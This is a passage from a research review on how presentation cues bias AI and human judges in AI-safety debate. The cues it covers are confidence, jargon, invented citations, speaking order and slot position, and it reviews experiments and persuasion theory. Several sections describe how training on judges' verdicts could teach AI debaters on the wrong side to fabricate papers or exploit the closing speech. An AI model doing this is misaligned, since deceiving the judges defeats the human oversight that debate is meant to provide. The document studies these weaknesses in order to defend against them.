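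| Emotional tone | A 57-point loss in one test, and changes of a few points either way in others | 0.29 standard deviations, on attitudes and behavior | Weakest: tone mixed with clarity or content, and human studies far from debate |
| Fluency | −1 to +2.5 points | 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, for repeated trivia | Good for models, though with an imperfect measure, and indirect for people |

Emotional tone has the largest effect on model judges, but it hurts the debater who uses it. Confidence has the second-largest effect, and fluency a much smaller one. The evidence is strongest for confidence, followed by fluency and then emotional tone. Confidence is therefore the most likely of the three to change a debate's outcome, especially when an honest debater hedges and the opponent does not. The ranking is much less certain for human judges, because the three effects were measured on different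 tasks and scales. Confidence still seems the strongest candidate, since Hosking and colleagues observed its effect in people who were judging AI answers and could look up the facts. Emotional tone might rank higher if training taught debaters to write subtler emotive critiques than the crude rewrites in these tests.

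## Do authority cues, jargon and equations make wrong answers credible?

Invented citations can make false answers much more credible to AI judges, including models from 2026. Jargon can also make explanations more credible to people, but mainly when the explanations are otherwise weak. Neat mathematical layout does little to mislead a strong model that can do the calculation itself. Authority and technical language seem to matter most when the judge can't check the claim.

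### The same answers with different authors

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested how source labels affect two judge models, using 100 pairs of explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. The prompt attributed each text to a human, a human expert in the field, a language model or an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the labels within each pair and measured how much more often the judge chose the first text when it had the more respectable label.

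| Labels compared | GPT-4o, explanations | Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert over unknown | +18 points | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Human over unknown | +7 | +3 | +14 | +6 |
| Human over language model | +4 | +6 | +16 | +22 |
| Language model over unknown | +4 | +5 | +4 | +5 |

They conclude that the judges rank experts above other humans, humans above language models, and language models above unknown sources. Swapping the labels takes the better one from one text and gives it to the other, so each figure is twice the verdict shift that Liu and colleagues' method for human judges would give. By that method, the expert label moved GPT-4o by 9 points, about as much as the manipulations in the detective debates moved people.

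The top and bottom of the ranking are less secure than the middle. The expert label was compared only with the unknown source, using one model and one kind of text. It was never compared directly with the human label, so it ranks higher only because 18 points is more than 7. At the bottom, a net change of four or five verdicts in 100 can't be statistically significant on its own, even if no verdict moved the other way. But all twelve comparisons among the other three labels point in the same direction, so their order is probably not just chance.

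The published results also include no unlabelled pairs, so they don't show whether GPT-4o trusted the expert, distrusted "an unknown source", or both. The judges were choosing the better text, so the experiment can't show that an expert label makes them accept a false answer.

Date labels had a larger effect than the expert label, a swing of 30 points against 18. GPT-4o chose the first of two explanations 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. Preferring the newer one may be partly sensible, because a real explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date.

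The judges gave a short reason with every verdict, citing qualities such as clarity and completeness but never a label. The prompt asked for the verdict before the reason, so the reason could only justify a choice already made. Detecting this bias would require swapping the labels, because the judges' written explanations don't show it.

### Invented research, expert certainty and textbook maths

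An invented citation goes further than a label because it adds false evidence. It still works much like a presentation feature, because the judge sees only the signs of research.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three judges on 500 pairs of answers for each of three styles. An older model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrote each wrong answer to look stronger and each right answer to look weaker, with instructions not to change the core claim. For example, one false answer cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as showing that phones die if charged past 100%, while the right answer says only that nothing in particular happens.

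| Wrong answer | Right answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented citations and scholarly jargon | Plain or casual | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| Expert certainty | Hedged | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Maths laid out as in a textbook | Plain text | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |

The percentages are judge accuracy. Gemma, a small open model from Google, did no better than a coin when the false answer had citations.

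Yin and colleagues don't report the judges' accuracy on the original answers, so the table doesn't directly show the effect of any style. It does limit how much two of the styles could have lowered accuracy. A judge that was right 97.6% of the time with the textbook layout can't have lost more than 2.4 points to it, even if it had been perfect before. By the same reasoning, expert certainty can have lowered Claude's accuracy by at most one point, and neither style can have lowered any of the three judges' accuracy by more than about nine.

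The certainty test can serve as a rough baseline for citations, because both sets of questions come from TruthfulQA. Claude found the true answer 99% of the time in that test even when it was hedged, so the questions weren't hard for it. Compared with that baseline, citations lowered accuracy by about 20 points for Claude and gpt-oss and about 42 for Gemma. In log-odds, Claude's loss is the largest, at 3.3 against 2.5 for Gemma and 1.6 for gpt-oss, although Claude's figure depends on only five errors in the certainty test.

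One reason a citation can mislead a judge that evidently knows the answer may be that citing a claim changes what the sentence asserts. One question asks what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism in the *Lancet* confirmed. The rewritten wrong answer says that Wakefield documented a link with vaccination, which fairly describes what the paper claimed, though the work was fraudulent and the journal retracted it. The right answer was rewritten to sound nervous and included the phrase "not totally sure though". A judge that chose the wrong answer may have been responding more to the wording of the question than to the prestige of the *Lancet*. The researchers read 50 rewrites of each kind and found that they preserved the factual content, but cases like this one may account for some of the 20 points.

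The maths questions were different because the judge could redo the working. In one, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the question asks how much fruit he has in total. The wrong solution, set out in labelled steps with a boxed answer, adds only the 90 extra pears to the bananas and gets 290. The right one reaches 490 in plain text. A judge that does the sum will find the error however the solution is formatted. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, too, an expert's approval barely raised the scores of wrong maths solutions.

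### Jargon fills a gap in the explanation

The best evidence on people concerns scientific explanations. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants. In the first three, people rated explanations that were circular, minimal or complete. A circular explanation only restates what it is supposed to explain. For example, the circular explanation of why some sweets give off sparks when crushed was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". The jargon version added colliding "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves". Some jargon versions added to the plain text, while others replaced part of it to keep the length the same.

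| Explanation | Satisfaction without jargon | Jargon added | Jargon in place of plain words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | −0.02, not significant | −0.31 |
| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08, not significant | −0.39 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, though it did not make them easier to understand. It made explanations harder to understand in every case except one, where adding it to a circular explanation made no significant difference.

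Cruz and Lombrozo propose that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical term fills it. For example, a reader told that scented candles cause bladder cancer by changing "base excision repair mechanisms" would assume that the mechanisms supply the missing link. Made-up words had this effect too. People still found the circular explanation more satisfying and less full of gaps when the researchers replaced "hydrolysis" with "dryholysis", which can't have taught them anything because it isn't a real word.

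Readers also took jargon as a sign that the source was an expert, but they did so for both complete and circular explanations. Apparent expertise alone therefore can't explain why jargon helped only the circular ones.

This matters for debate because the wrong side is more likely to have a gap in its explanation. A debater arguing that the pilot turned back out of fear has to explain why the pilot looked at the gauge twice, and a phrase such as "acute decisional avoidance" may seem to explain it. The correct side can usually connect its evidence to its answer and gains nothing from such jargon. But circular explanations with added jargon still got a satisfaction rating of only about 3.5, compared with 4.4 for complete explanations in plain words. Jargon closed roughly two-fifths of the gap between circular and complete explanations. If satisfaction predicts verdicts, a debater with a complete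 explanation and room to give it should still come out ahead.

Older experiments tested other ways of making writing look rigorous. Eriksson (2012) found that readers were more impressed by scientific abstracts that included a meaningless equation, and Weisberg and colleagues (2008) studied explanations padded with irrelevant neuroscience. Cruz and Lombrozo note that technical language has made explanations more satisfying across mathematics, neuroscience and other natural sciences, and that extra length doesn't account for all of the effect. The equation result doesn't conflict with the model judges' resistance to textbook layout, because the models could check the sums about fruit, while a lay reader can't tell that an equation in an abstract is meaningless.

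### Jargon can also put readers off

Other experiments found that jargon has drawbacks. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019), with 650 participants, jargon made text about new technology harder to process, and readers became more resistant to persuasion and less willing to support the technology. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (2025) found that jargon lowered neither the credibility of the information nor the apparent expertise of its source, but scientists who avoided it seemed more honest and well-meaning.

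The effect of jargon on credibility depends on the intended audience. In *How Experts’ Use of Medical Technical Jargon in Different Types of Online Health Forums Affects Perceived Information Credibility*, 98 lay people read posts by medical experts. They found experts who used a lot of jargon more competent but less honest and less benevolent. They also found the same jargon-heavy information more credible on a forum for professionals than on one that gave advice to the public. A debater addressing a lay judge is closer to the second case, so jargon may be less persuasive there.

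The effect of jargon may depend on the judge's instructions. Huang and Wang (2024), in *Overcoming Confirmation Bias in Misinformation Correction*, found that jargon in a correction of climate misinformation helped when readers had been told to focus on accuracy and hurt when they had no particular motive. Debate judges are always told to be accurate, but the jargon in this experiment supported a true claim, so the result doesn't show whether accuracy-minded readers would also respond well to jargon supporting a false one.

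These mixed results make the uncertain jargon estimate from the detective debates less surprising. Most of them also concern satisfaction, trust or support, whereas a debate judge has to pick a side. Research on product claims comes closer to measuring a decision. In an experiment with 621 American adults who had symptoms of anxiety or depression, *The Role of Scientific Language In User Trust of Mental Health Apps* (Falgoust and Kushlev, 2026) found that scientific wording made apps seem more effective and less risky, and made people more inclined to use them. Individual differences among participants didn't change this.

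The same cue can convince one reader and make another wary. In interviews for *Navigating persuasive strategies in online health misinformation*, one older adult believed a false claim that sunscreen causes breast cancer because the speaker "named the chemicals that were in the sunscreen". Another said that unfamiliar words would prompt them to look the words up, which a judge in a debate over a hidden story usually can't do.

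### Why a judge is partly right to trust them

Experts use technical terms, and careful writers cite sources. Cruz and Lombrozo call jargon a defining feature of expert communities, so it may help identify who knows the subject. A judge who can't evaluate the evidence directly would lose information by ignoring who seems knowledgeable.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the correct side cites a source in 60% of debates and the wrong side in 30%. A judge who knows nothing else sides with whichever debater is the only one to cite, and guesses when both or neither do. If c and w are the citation rates of the correct and wrong sides, the judge's accuracy is

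50% + (c − w)/2.

That makes the judge right 65% of the time, which is useful. Suppose training then rewards wins, and debaters arguing the wrong side learn to invent papers, so that they cite papers in 90% of debates while the correct side still cites only real ones. A judge following the same rule is now right 35% of the time. The rule was reasonable when the judge learned it, but training changed how the debaters behave.

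The philosophical paper *Technical Language as Evidence of Expertise* examines speakers who try to convince an audience of their expertise by using terms they know it won't understand. Training debaters on judges' verdicts could produce the same habit without the intention.

Telling the judge to ignore citations partly works. When Yin and colleagues warned their judges that fake references don't make an answer correct and that casual answers may be true, accuracy rose from 79% to 91% for Claude, from 71% to 83% for gpt-oss and from 51% to 75% for Gemma. But the citations in their test were always fake and always on the wrong answer, so a judge that treated every citation as a sign of lying would have scored 100%. In the invented example, that judge would be right 65% of the time after the debaters' training but only 35% before it. The test doesn't show whether the warning made the judges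 more discerning or just more suspicious. Testing them with genuine citations on right answers would settle it.

### What an opponent's challenge can add

Neither these experiments nor the detective debates let an opponent reply to the cue.

If a debater cites an invented paper, the opponent can easily say that it doesn't exist. But the judge then has only one debater's word against the other's, and the debater defending the wrong answer can make the same accusation against a real paper. If both debaters always make this accusation, the judge learns nothing from it. Irving and colleagues' premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie fails here unless the refutation points to something the judge can verify.

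Software can check some citations, as it checked quotes in Khan and colleagues' debates. A lookup in a database of publications would catch the invented Sokolov paper. It would pass Wakefield's paper, which did appear in the *Lancet*, so the opponent would have to point out the retraction. Software and opponents also catch different problems with quotes.

A technical term is easier to challenge, because the judge can test it. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, people read an explanation and then tried either to answer a follow-up question about it or to write their own explanation. Both exercises reduced the advantage that jargon gave circular explanations. After people tried writing their own, satisfaction with the jargon version fell by 0.42, while satisfaction with the plain version rose by 0.13. An opponent could ask the judge to put the argument for "acute decisional avoidance" into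 ordinary words and see how much it still explains. Simply calling the phrase empty would probably do less, since the participants discovered what was missing when they couldn't supply it themselves. The debater who used the term could also reply with a sensible definition, or with more jargon.

*Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) starts from the finding that misinformation often continues to influence people's reasoning after it has been corrected. Yin and colleagues saw something comparable when they asked Claude to review its own verdicts for bias and then reconsider them. Claude typically recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased because the answer addressed the question. Of the 106 pairs Claude had judged wrongly, this review corrected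 28, while the warning beforehand corrected 62.

The warning and the review differed in their instructions as well as their timing. The warning told the judge to disregard references, whereas the review asked whether bias had affected the verdict and told the judge to answer no in unclear cases. Still, the reviews show that a judge can accept an opponent's point about a citation without changing its verdict. An opponent who exposes a fake source would do well to then explain why the answer is false.

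## Does speaking or appearing first change the verdict?

Position bias is the tendency to favour an argument because of where or when it appears. An argument may gain from its slot, meaning its place and label in the text the judge reads. A debater may also gain from speaking first, because the judge sees that side's account before any other, or from speaking last, because nobody can reply. Slot bias was strong in older judge models, but tests of newer ones conflict. The evidence on speaking first or last is weaker than it looks, because in both main experiments another factor that could explain the result changed along with the speaking order.

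### The slot an answer occupies

A judge model usually reads two answers labelled A and B, followed by the arguments for each. Khan and colleagues gave every debate transcript to their judge models twice, swapping the labels the second time. The swap also moved the arguments for the original answer A to second place within each round. The arguments stayed the same, so a judge that weighed only those would choose the same answer both times.

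The judge models' verdicts often depended on which slot an answer was in. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest judge, had the largest slot bias in every protocol, and the researchers suspect that weaker models resort to guessing. GPT-4-Base, a version without chat training, always chose A.

They expected GPT-4-Turbo to be about 50% confident whenever the swap reversed its verdict. Its confidence did drop in those debates, but in 25% of cases it was over 98% confident despite reversing its verdict. The paper probably means 25% of the reversed verdicts, though it could mean 25% of all debates. Either way, discarding low-confidence verdicts would not have caught these reversals. The prompt asked for a single letter, so the judge might have been less sure if it had reasoned first.

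Human judges showed little position bias when they read a debate, but more when they saw only the question and the two answers. This suggests that people fall back on position when they have no other basis for choosing. Khan and colleagues describe people as much less biased than the models in one passage and about as biased as GPT-4-Turbo in another, so the gap between people and the best judge model was probably small.

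### Why five newer judges showed almost none

Soumik found almost no bias toward either answer slot in five newer judge models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each judge compared 50 pairs of identical answers, and its score was the share of verdicts for slot A minus the share for slot B. No judge scored above 0.04, a margin of two verdicts in 50. Soumik suggests that better instruction tuning has removed the bias.

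Newer models may well have improved, but identical answers make this an easy test because the judge could call a tie, which was the right verdict. A judge that calls a tie whenever two answers match, but picks A whenever it can't decide between two different ones, would show no bias on this test. It would still be badly biased in a debate, where the answers always conflict and the judge must choose.

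Soumik also cites Bellibatlu's 2026 benchmark, *JudgeSense*, in which eight of nine judges always answered A when comparing pairs. That result is hard to reconcile with Soumik's unless slot bias depends heavily on the task. Anyone running a debate can easily check for it by judging the same transcripts in both orders.

### How averaging over both orders removes a slot bias

Suppose a judge would choose the true answer 70% of the time without slot bias, but the bias makes it 10 percentage points more likely to choose whichever answer is labeled A. It then chooses the true answer 80% of the time when that answer is A and 60% when it is B. The average over the two orders is 70%, so the bias cancels.

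If the bias is a constant shift in log-odds, averaging the probabilities from the two orders does not quite cancel it. A shift of 0.5 turns 70% into 79.4% in one order and 58.6% in the other, which average 69.0%. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives exactly 70%.

Averaging the two orders also exposes confident reversals. If a judge gives the fuel leak a 98% probability in one order and 2% in the other, the average is 50%, so the judge has no real preference. When a judge returns only verdicts, Soumik's rule is to record a tie if the two orders disagree.

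### People were more often right when the correct side spoke first

Liu and colleagues report that speaking order had a large effect on human judges. In their detective debates, judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < .001). In the plain debates the gap was wider, at 75% against 32%. Overall, speaking order shifted verdicts by 11 points towards the first speaker (half the overall gap), more than the 8.6-point shift from the manipulations.

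But the speaking order never varied within a story. The correct side opened every debate about the quarterback and the necklace, and the wrong side opened every debate about the trophy and the briefcase. The gap between 63% and 41% could therefore come from differences between the stories. If the quarterback and necklace debates gave judges better evidence, judges would have done better on them whoever spoke first.

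Liu and colleagues write that they avoided confounding by balancing speaking order, with two stories each way. This protects their estimate of the manipulations' effects, but not their estimate of the effect of speaking order. The p-value is calculated as if each of the 369 judges were a separate test of speaking order, but the researchers set the order only four times, once per story. There are six ways to choose the two stories in which the correct side opens, so the two easiest stories would both land in that group one time in six by chance, however many judges took part.

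Other figures in their materials suggest how hard each story was. Six language models judged all 68 debates during screening. Readers of a mystery website had also voted on the suspects after reading the whole story, and the last column counts only their guilty votes for the two suspects in the debate.

| Story | Side that spoke first | Human judges who were right | Model verdicts that were right | Readers' guilty votes that went to the culprit |
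| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quarterback | Correct | 72% | 51% | 84% |
| Necklace | Correct | 66% | 34% | 53% |
| Trophy | Wrong | 51% | 71% | 86% |
| Briefcase | Wrong | 29% | 56% | 58% |

The human column covers only the judges who explained their verdicts, so it doesn't average exactly to 63% and 41%.

The quarterback and necklace debates, in which the correct side spoke first, do not seem to have been easier for everyone, because the models did worse on them. The models were right 43% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 63% when it spoke second, almost the reverse of the human result. The website readers did about equally well on the two pairs of stories. The human judges did about as well as those readers when the correct side spoke first and about 32 points worse when it spoke second.

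This makes a real preference for the first speaker more plausible but doesn't establish one. The website readers saw every clue, while the judges saw only what the debaters chose to use. People and models may also have weighed the clues differently. The case in the briefcase story rests largely on how two train porters behaved, and across all the stories, human judges who relied on someone's behaviour were right only 29% of the time. Running every story in both orders would have separated the effect of speaking order from the effect of the story.

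### Primacy and recency

Psychologists have found both primacy, an advantage for what comes first, and recency, an advantage for what comes last. Miller and Campbell (1959), in *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements*, presented the two sides of a damages trial in separate blocks. The first block had the advantage when the second followed immediately and people gave their opinions a week later. The second block had the advantage when it came a week after the first and people gave their opinions immediately afterwards. With no delay at either point, as in a written debate, neither block had a clear advantage.

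Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, offer a model of how recency can arise even without forgetting. In a simplified version, an argument of strength s moves a belief p by a fraction of the room left:

argument in favour: p + s(1 − p)

argument against: p − sp.

Suppose a judge starts at 50% for the fuel leak and hears two arguments, each of strength 0.4. The argument for the leak raises the belief to 70%. The argument for fear then lowers it by 0.4 × 70, or 28 points, to 42%. In the opposite order, the belief falls to 30% and then rises to 58%. Although the arguments are equally strong, the side that speaks last ends up ahead, because the first argument leaves the second more room to move the belief.

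The model predicts recency when people revise their belief after every item, as the judges in Michael and colleagues' debates did by stating a probability after each round. When people judge only once, at the end, it predicts primacy for a short series of simple items and recency for complex material. Liu and colleagues' judges gave one verdict, which fits primacy, but six speeches about a theft are not simple items, which points to recency. So neither theory gives a firm reason to expect the result Liu and colleagues report.

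### The last word in a sequential debate

In a sequential debate, the debaters alternate, and each sees everything the other has said so far. If each gives three speeches, the second debater can answer all three of the opponent's, but the first can answer only two because the second speaks last.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether speaking order affects the verdict. Four models, including GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, debated 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners. Each pair of models debated 290 times, and the second debater won significantly more than half of the debates in every pairing but one. The paper gives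 the counts only in a chart, but a majority of 290 debates has to be at least 56% to be significant. Because the questions have no agreed answers, the experiment can't show whether the last word makes a judge less accurate.

The way the debaters got their positions may account for part of this advantage. The opener chose a position, and the second debater had to take the other one. Before the opener chose, the researchers described to it a judge whose views conflicted with its own, which they had measured earlier. Openers often switched to the position this judge would favor, but the real judge was told only to be objective. The opener was therefore often defending a position it had previously rejected, and the judge model may have been inclined to reject it too.

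The second debater may have won partly because it got the more popular position. Two other results make this plausible. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held, and on a given question the judge chose the same position in about 86% of the sequential debates. Carro and colleagues reran each debate with the other model opening, but the new opener chose its position in the same way, so the rerun doesn't rule out this explanation.

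In the detective debates, the six models also sided with the second speaker, in 60% of their verdicts. These verdicts don't have the same problem, because Liu and colleagues assigned the positions themselves. Speaking second was less of an advantage than usual in these debates, since the rebuttals didn't answer the opponent's actual words. However, the 60% figure comes from only four stories. Model judges probably favor whoever speaks last, but the size of the advantage is unknown.

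### Why swapping can't remove the last word, and what simultaneous turns do

Khan and colleagues could reorder their transcripts because neither argument in a round replied to the other. Carro and colleagues didn't reorder their sequential debates because that would put replies before the arguments they answer. An experimenter could swap the labels A and B without moving the speeches, but the last speaker would still benefit from having read everything the opponent wrote.

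In an invented example, an unbiased judge would be right 70% of the time. Being labeled A raises an answer's chance of being picked by 10 percentage points, and speaking last raises a side's chance by 8.

| Judge accuracy | True answer labelled A | True answer labelled B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong side speaks last | 72% | 52% | 62% |
| Correct side speaks last | 88% | 68% | 78% |

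Averaging across a row removes the effect of the label, but the result is still 8 points too low or too high. To get back to 70%, the experimenter has to generate a second debate in which the other side closes. This corrects the average over many debates, but each verdict is still tilted towards whoever spoke last. Training that rewards individual wins would therefore still reward good use of the closing speech, and critics can learn to exploit it.

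With simultaneous turns, both debaters write each round at the same time and see only the earlier rounds. In a three-round debate, each can answer two of the opponent's speeches, and neither has the advantage of the last word. The judge still has to read one speech before the other, so a slot bias can remain. Because neither speech in a round responds to the other, the experimenter can deal with this bias by swapping their order and averaging the results.

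The debate format can also change which debater looks better. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a higher Elo rating than GPT-4o in sequential debates (−54 versus −60) but a lower one in simultaneous debates (−88 versus −35).

Simultaneous turns leave both final speeches unanswered, so either debater can save a misleading claim for the last round, when the opponent can no longer expose it. Liu and colleagues limited this problem in their sequential debates by forbidding new evidence in the rebuttals. Adding rounds doesn't solve it, since there is always a last one. Khan and colleagues' judge models were most accurate after one or two rounds, but the researchers used three so that a debater could criticize the opponent in the second and defend itself in the third.

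## When do judges follow cues instead of reasons?

Persuasion psychologists generally hold that people follow cues when they lack the motivation or the ability to weigh the arguments. Debate judges are usually motivated but short of knowledge, so presentation should affect them most on points they can't check. Experiments on AI persuasion give this some support. Factual claims persuade people more than style does, but false claims persuade them about as much as true ones.

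### Two theories of persuasion

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model around 1980. Elaboration is their word for thinking about the arguments in a message. On the central route, people weigh the arguments and change their minds if they find them convincing. On the peripheral route, they rely on a cue, such as the speaker's apparent expertise. The routes are the two ends of a continuum. As people think harder, the quality of the arguments matters more and the cues matter less.

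People fall back on cues when they lack either the motivation to evaluate a message carefully or the ability, which includes knowledge, time and attention. For instance, jurors may badly want to reach the right verdict but be unable to follow an expert witness's jargon. They then judge the witness by credentials or confidence, according to Simply Psychology's reference article *Elaboration Likelihood Model*.

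*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, by the psychologist Shelly Chaiken (1980), proposes a similar theory. Systematic processing means evaluating the arguments. Heuristic processing means applying a simple rule learned from experience, such as that experts are usually right. Rules save effort but cause mistakes, so Chaiken expected people to think systematically when being right matters to them or to others, as when jurors decide on a verdict.

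In the heuristic-systematic model, people can use cues and weigh arguments at the same time, and they think only until they feel confident enough. A judge who starts out motivated but finds one debater obviously more expert might therefore become confident early and read the rest carelessly.

Chaiken tested the theory on students who read a message from a likable or unlikable speaker giving two or six arguments. Students who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the speaker's likability made no difference. For students who expected to discuss something else, likability mattered and the number of arguments didn't. But readers can notice that a message has many arguments without thinking about them, so the number may itself have been a cue.

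### The exam experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, avoided this problem by giving every message eight arguments and the same length. They played 145 students a recording that argued for a compulsory exam before graduation. They told half the students that the exam might start the next year, when it would affect them, and the other half that it might start in ten years. The strong arguments cited statistics, such as rising test scores at universities with the exam. The weak ones relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as a friend of the author who took the exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The researchers attributed the message to either a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or a high school class.

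The table shows the students' average attitude to the exam, in units of about one standard deviation. Students who heard no message averaged −0.18.

| | Strong arguments, expert | Strong arguments, non-expert | Weak arguments, expert | Weak arguments, non-expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam next year | +0.64 | +0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years | +0.40 | −0.12 | +0.25 | −0.64 |

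When the exam would affect the students, strong arguments made their attitudes 1.1 units more favorable than weak ones did, while an expert source made them only 0.1 units more favorable. When the exam wouldn't affect them, the effect of argument strength fell to 0.3 and the effect of expertise rose to 0.7. Both interactions were statistically significant, though the expertise interaction barely was (F = 3.92, against a threshold of about 3.91).

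The table also suggests what could happen when the less impressive speaker in a debate has the better argument. When the exam was close, strong arguments from the school class scored a full unit higher than weak ones from the commission. When it was ten years away, the commission's weak arguments scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

The students with little at stake remembered as many of the arguments as the others did, so they had listened, but they seem not to have evaluated what they heard. Similarly, a debate judge who can list both sides' points may not have weighed them.

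This experiment varied motivation, and all the students knew equally little about the proposal. Its results are therefore weaker evidence about the ability to evaluate arguments, which is the main problem for debate judges. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, found that people who could recall relevant information used it to evaluate the message critically, while those who couldn't seemed to rely on outward cues and were more easily persuaded.

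Knowledge doesn't always help, though. In two experiments reported in the dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, personal stakes made people more sensitive to argument strength only if they knew little about the topic, possibly because knowledgeable people already have a view to defend. This is encouraging for debate, where judges usually know little about the question and have no prior opinion on it, for example when it concerns a theft in a fictional story.

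### How well the prediction has held up

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern with magazine advertisements. Argument quality mattered more to students who were highly involved with the product, and celebrity endorsers mattered more to those who were less involved.

The broadest test is a meta-analysis by Carpenter (2015), which combined 134 effects. According to Simply Psychology's summary, strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones when people were processing centrally, as the model predicts. This difference was smaller in studies that measured attitudes before and after the message. The summary gives no effect sizes, so it supports the direction of the prediction but not an estimate of how much a judge's motivation or ability matters. The meta-analysis also concerned argument quality, and this report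 has less evidence for the complementary claim about cues.

The type of motivation matters too. In *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, a review of the research, Johnson and Eagly (1989) found that involvement affects persuasion differently depending on whether it comes from people's values, outcomes they care about or the impression they make on others. The exam experiment concerned outcomes, and so does a bonus for a correct verdict. Judges of debates about politics or morality may be involved through their values, so the exam results are a poorer guide to their judgments.

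### One process or two?

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argued that people use a single process, drawing conclusions from whatever evidence they can handle. In many experiments the arguments were long and complex while the cues were short and simple, so unmotivated people may have used the cues because they were easier. Kruglanski and Thompson found that an expert's résumé several pages long, which takes effort to evaluate, persuaded only people who were thinking hard. By their account, the distinction between the routes tends to disappear once cues and arguments are equally long, complex and relevant.

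Under the single-process theory, different features of a debate could mislead judges. A judge short of time will respond to whatever is easy to use, such as a bold heading or a short, decisive quote. If so, making good evidence easier to use would help as much as removing cues.

The two-route theory is also hard to refute, because the same feature can play several roles. A speaker's expertise might be a cue for one listener, an argument for another, and a reason to pay closer attention for a third. Researchers often infer how hard people thought from whether argument quality affected them, then use the same result to support the theory.

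### What counts as a strong argument

Petty and Cacioppo chose their strong arguments by asking other students what thoughts each one prompted. Arguments that prompted mostly favourable thoughts counted as strong, and those that prompted mostly objections counted as weak, so it is unsurprising that strong arguments persuade people who think about them. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) discusses this criticism. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe compared the finding to the discovery that bachelors are unmarried. The definition doesn't guarantee the whole result, since it doesn't imply that students with little at stake will follow the expert.

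The criticism matters more for debate than for advertising. A strong argument in these experiments is one that people like after thinking about it, and it may not be true. Careful thought protects a judge from a weak argument only if the judge can see the weakness. If a debater says that the pilot's hands shook because he was afraid, a judge who thinks hard about this may find it convincing, because the fact that would undermine it is in a story the judge can't read.

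The classic arguments also differed in how desirable their claimed consequences were, which is irrelevant in debates about facts. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* (Areni and Lutz, 1988) found that the arguments mixed strength, meaning how likely a claimed consequence is, with valence, meaning how desirable it is. *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model* (Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken) varied the two separately and found that arguments with more desirable consequences were more persuasive. A debate judge has to decide what is probable, so experiments on exam policy may not show how well people judge probability when they are motivated.

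### When a cue is evidence

Expertise is often a good reason to believe someone. *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model* (Madsen and Wong, 2023) compared the two-route theory with one in which people combine argument quality and source reliability as probability theory recommends. Participants read about a fictitious character and judged how strongly that character would believe a claim. Both argument quality and source reliability affected their answers, but how carefully the character was thinking did not change either effect. This is only weak evidence against the two-route theory, because participants were predicting someone else's belief and were not being persuaded themselves.

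A judge who follows the Bayesian theory can also appear to use two routes. Suppose an expert label is worth 0.5 in log-odds to a judge. If the arguments are evenly balanced, the label raises the chance of choosing the labelled side from 50% to 62%. If the arguments already give that side a 90% chance, the label raises it to only 94%. The cue seems to matter a third as much, although the judge gives it the same weight. Before concluding that a judge has stopped relying on a cue, an experimenter should check that its effect has also shrunk in log-odds.

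### What the theories predict for a debate judge

Judges in debate experiments usually have a reason to be accurate, such as a bonus, and know that someone will check their answers. But their motivation may be weaker in practice. An annotator who gives hundreds of verdicts a day has good reason to save effort. Liu and colleagues offered their judges only 50 cents for choosing correctly.

A judge's ability to evaluate an argument depends on the point at issue. A judge can notice a contradiction or check whether a verified quote supports a claim, but can't check what is in the rest of the story. Cues should therefore matter least where the debaters argue over quoted evidence and most where each only asserts an interpretation. Results already reported fit this prediction. Khan and colleagues' human judges showed more position bias when they saw only the answers than when they had a debate to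 read. Cruz and Lombrozo's readers preferred jargon only in explanations that had a gap.

A debate opponent should also help judges follow reasons instead of cues. On the central route, persuasion depends on the thoughts a message prompts, and a judge who knows little may not think of the right objection. An opponent can supply it, but the judge must still be able to evaluate it, which is harder if the judge cannot check the opponent's evidence either.

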